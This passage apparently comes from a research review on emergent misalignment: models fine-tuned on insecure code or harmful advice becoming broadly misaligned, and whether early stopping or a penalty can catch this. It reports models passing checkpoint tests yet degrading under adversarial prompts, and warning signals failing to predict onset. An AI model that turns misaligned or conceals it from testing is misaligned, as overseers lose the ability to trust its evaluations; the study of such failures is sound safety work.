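If a penalty mainly delays the behaviour, the developer can stop training before it returns. Schreiber and Goldstein studied early stopping without a penalty. They saved each model every five steps during fine-tuning on insecure code, and looked for the last saved version that was not significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, this version had already learned at least 90% of the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% by step 8 of 40, just before its alignment began to deteriorate.

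Early stopping worked much less well with reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average about 39% of the way through the task, compared with 93% for code, and no run could be stopped with 90% of the task learned and no misalignment. Some of this is probably narrow learning rather than emergent misalignment, because the test included questions about safety and harm that resemble the training data. But when the trained behaviour is close to the unwanted one, a model learns both at nearly the same time. Bad financial advice, which BLOCK-EM used, is probably closer to the medical case than to insecure code.

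A penalty could widen that gap. In BLOCK-EM's one-epoch runs, the model learned the bad financial advice while misalignment stayed low, so the penalty may be most practical when combined with a well-chosen stopping point.

Choosing the stopping point requires testing the model's behaviour at each checkpoint. *An Emergent Mirage* looked for warning signs in the gradients and in the direction of the adapter's changes, and found none that reliably coincided with the onset of misalignment. It also found that models could repeatedly become misaligned and then realign once the responses were similar in length, so a model that passes at one checkpoint may fail after the next batch of data.

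A model that passes the test may still have learned something harmful. Under adversarial prompts, Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped DeepSeek model deteriorated about as much as the copy trained on secure code, but their early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version. Early stopping also protects only the developer's own run, because anyone who can fine-tune the released model can continue where the developer stopped.
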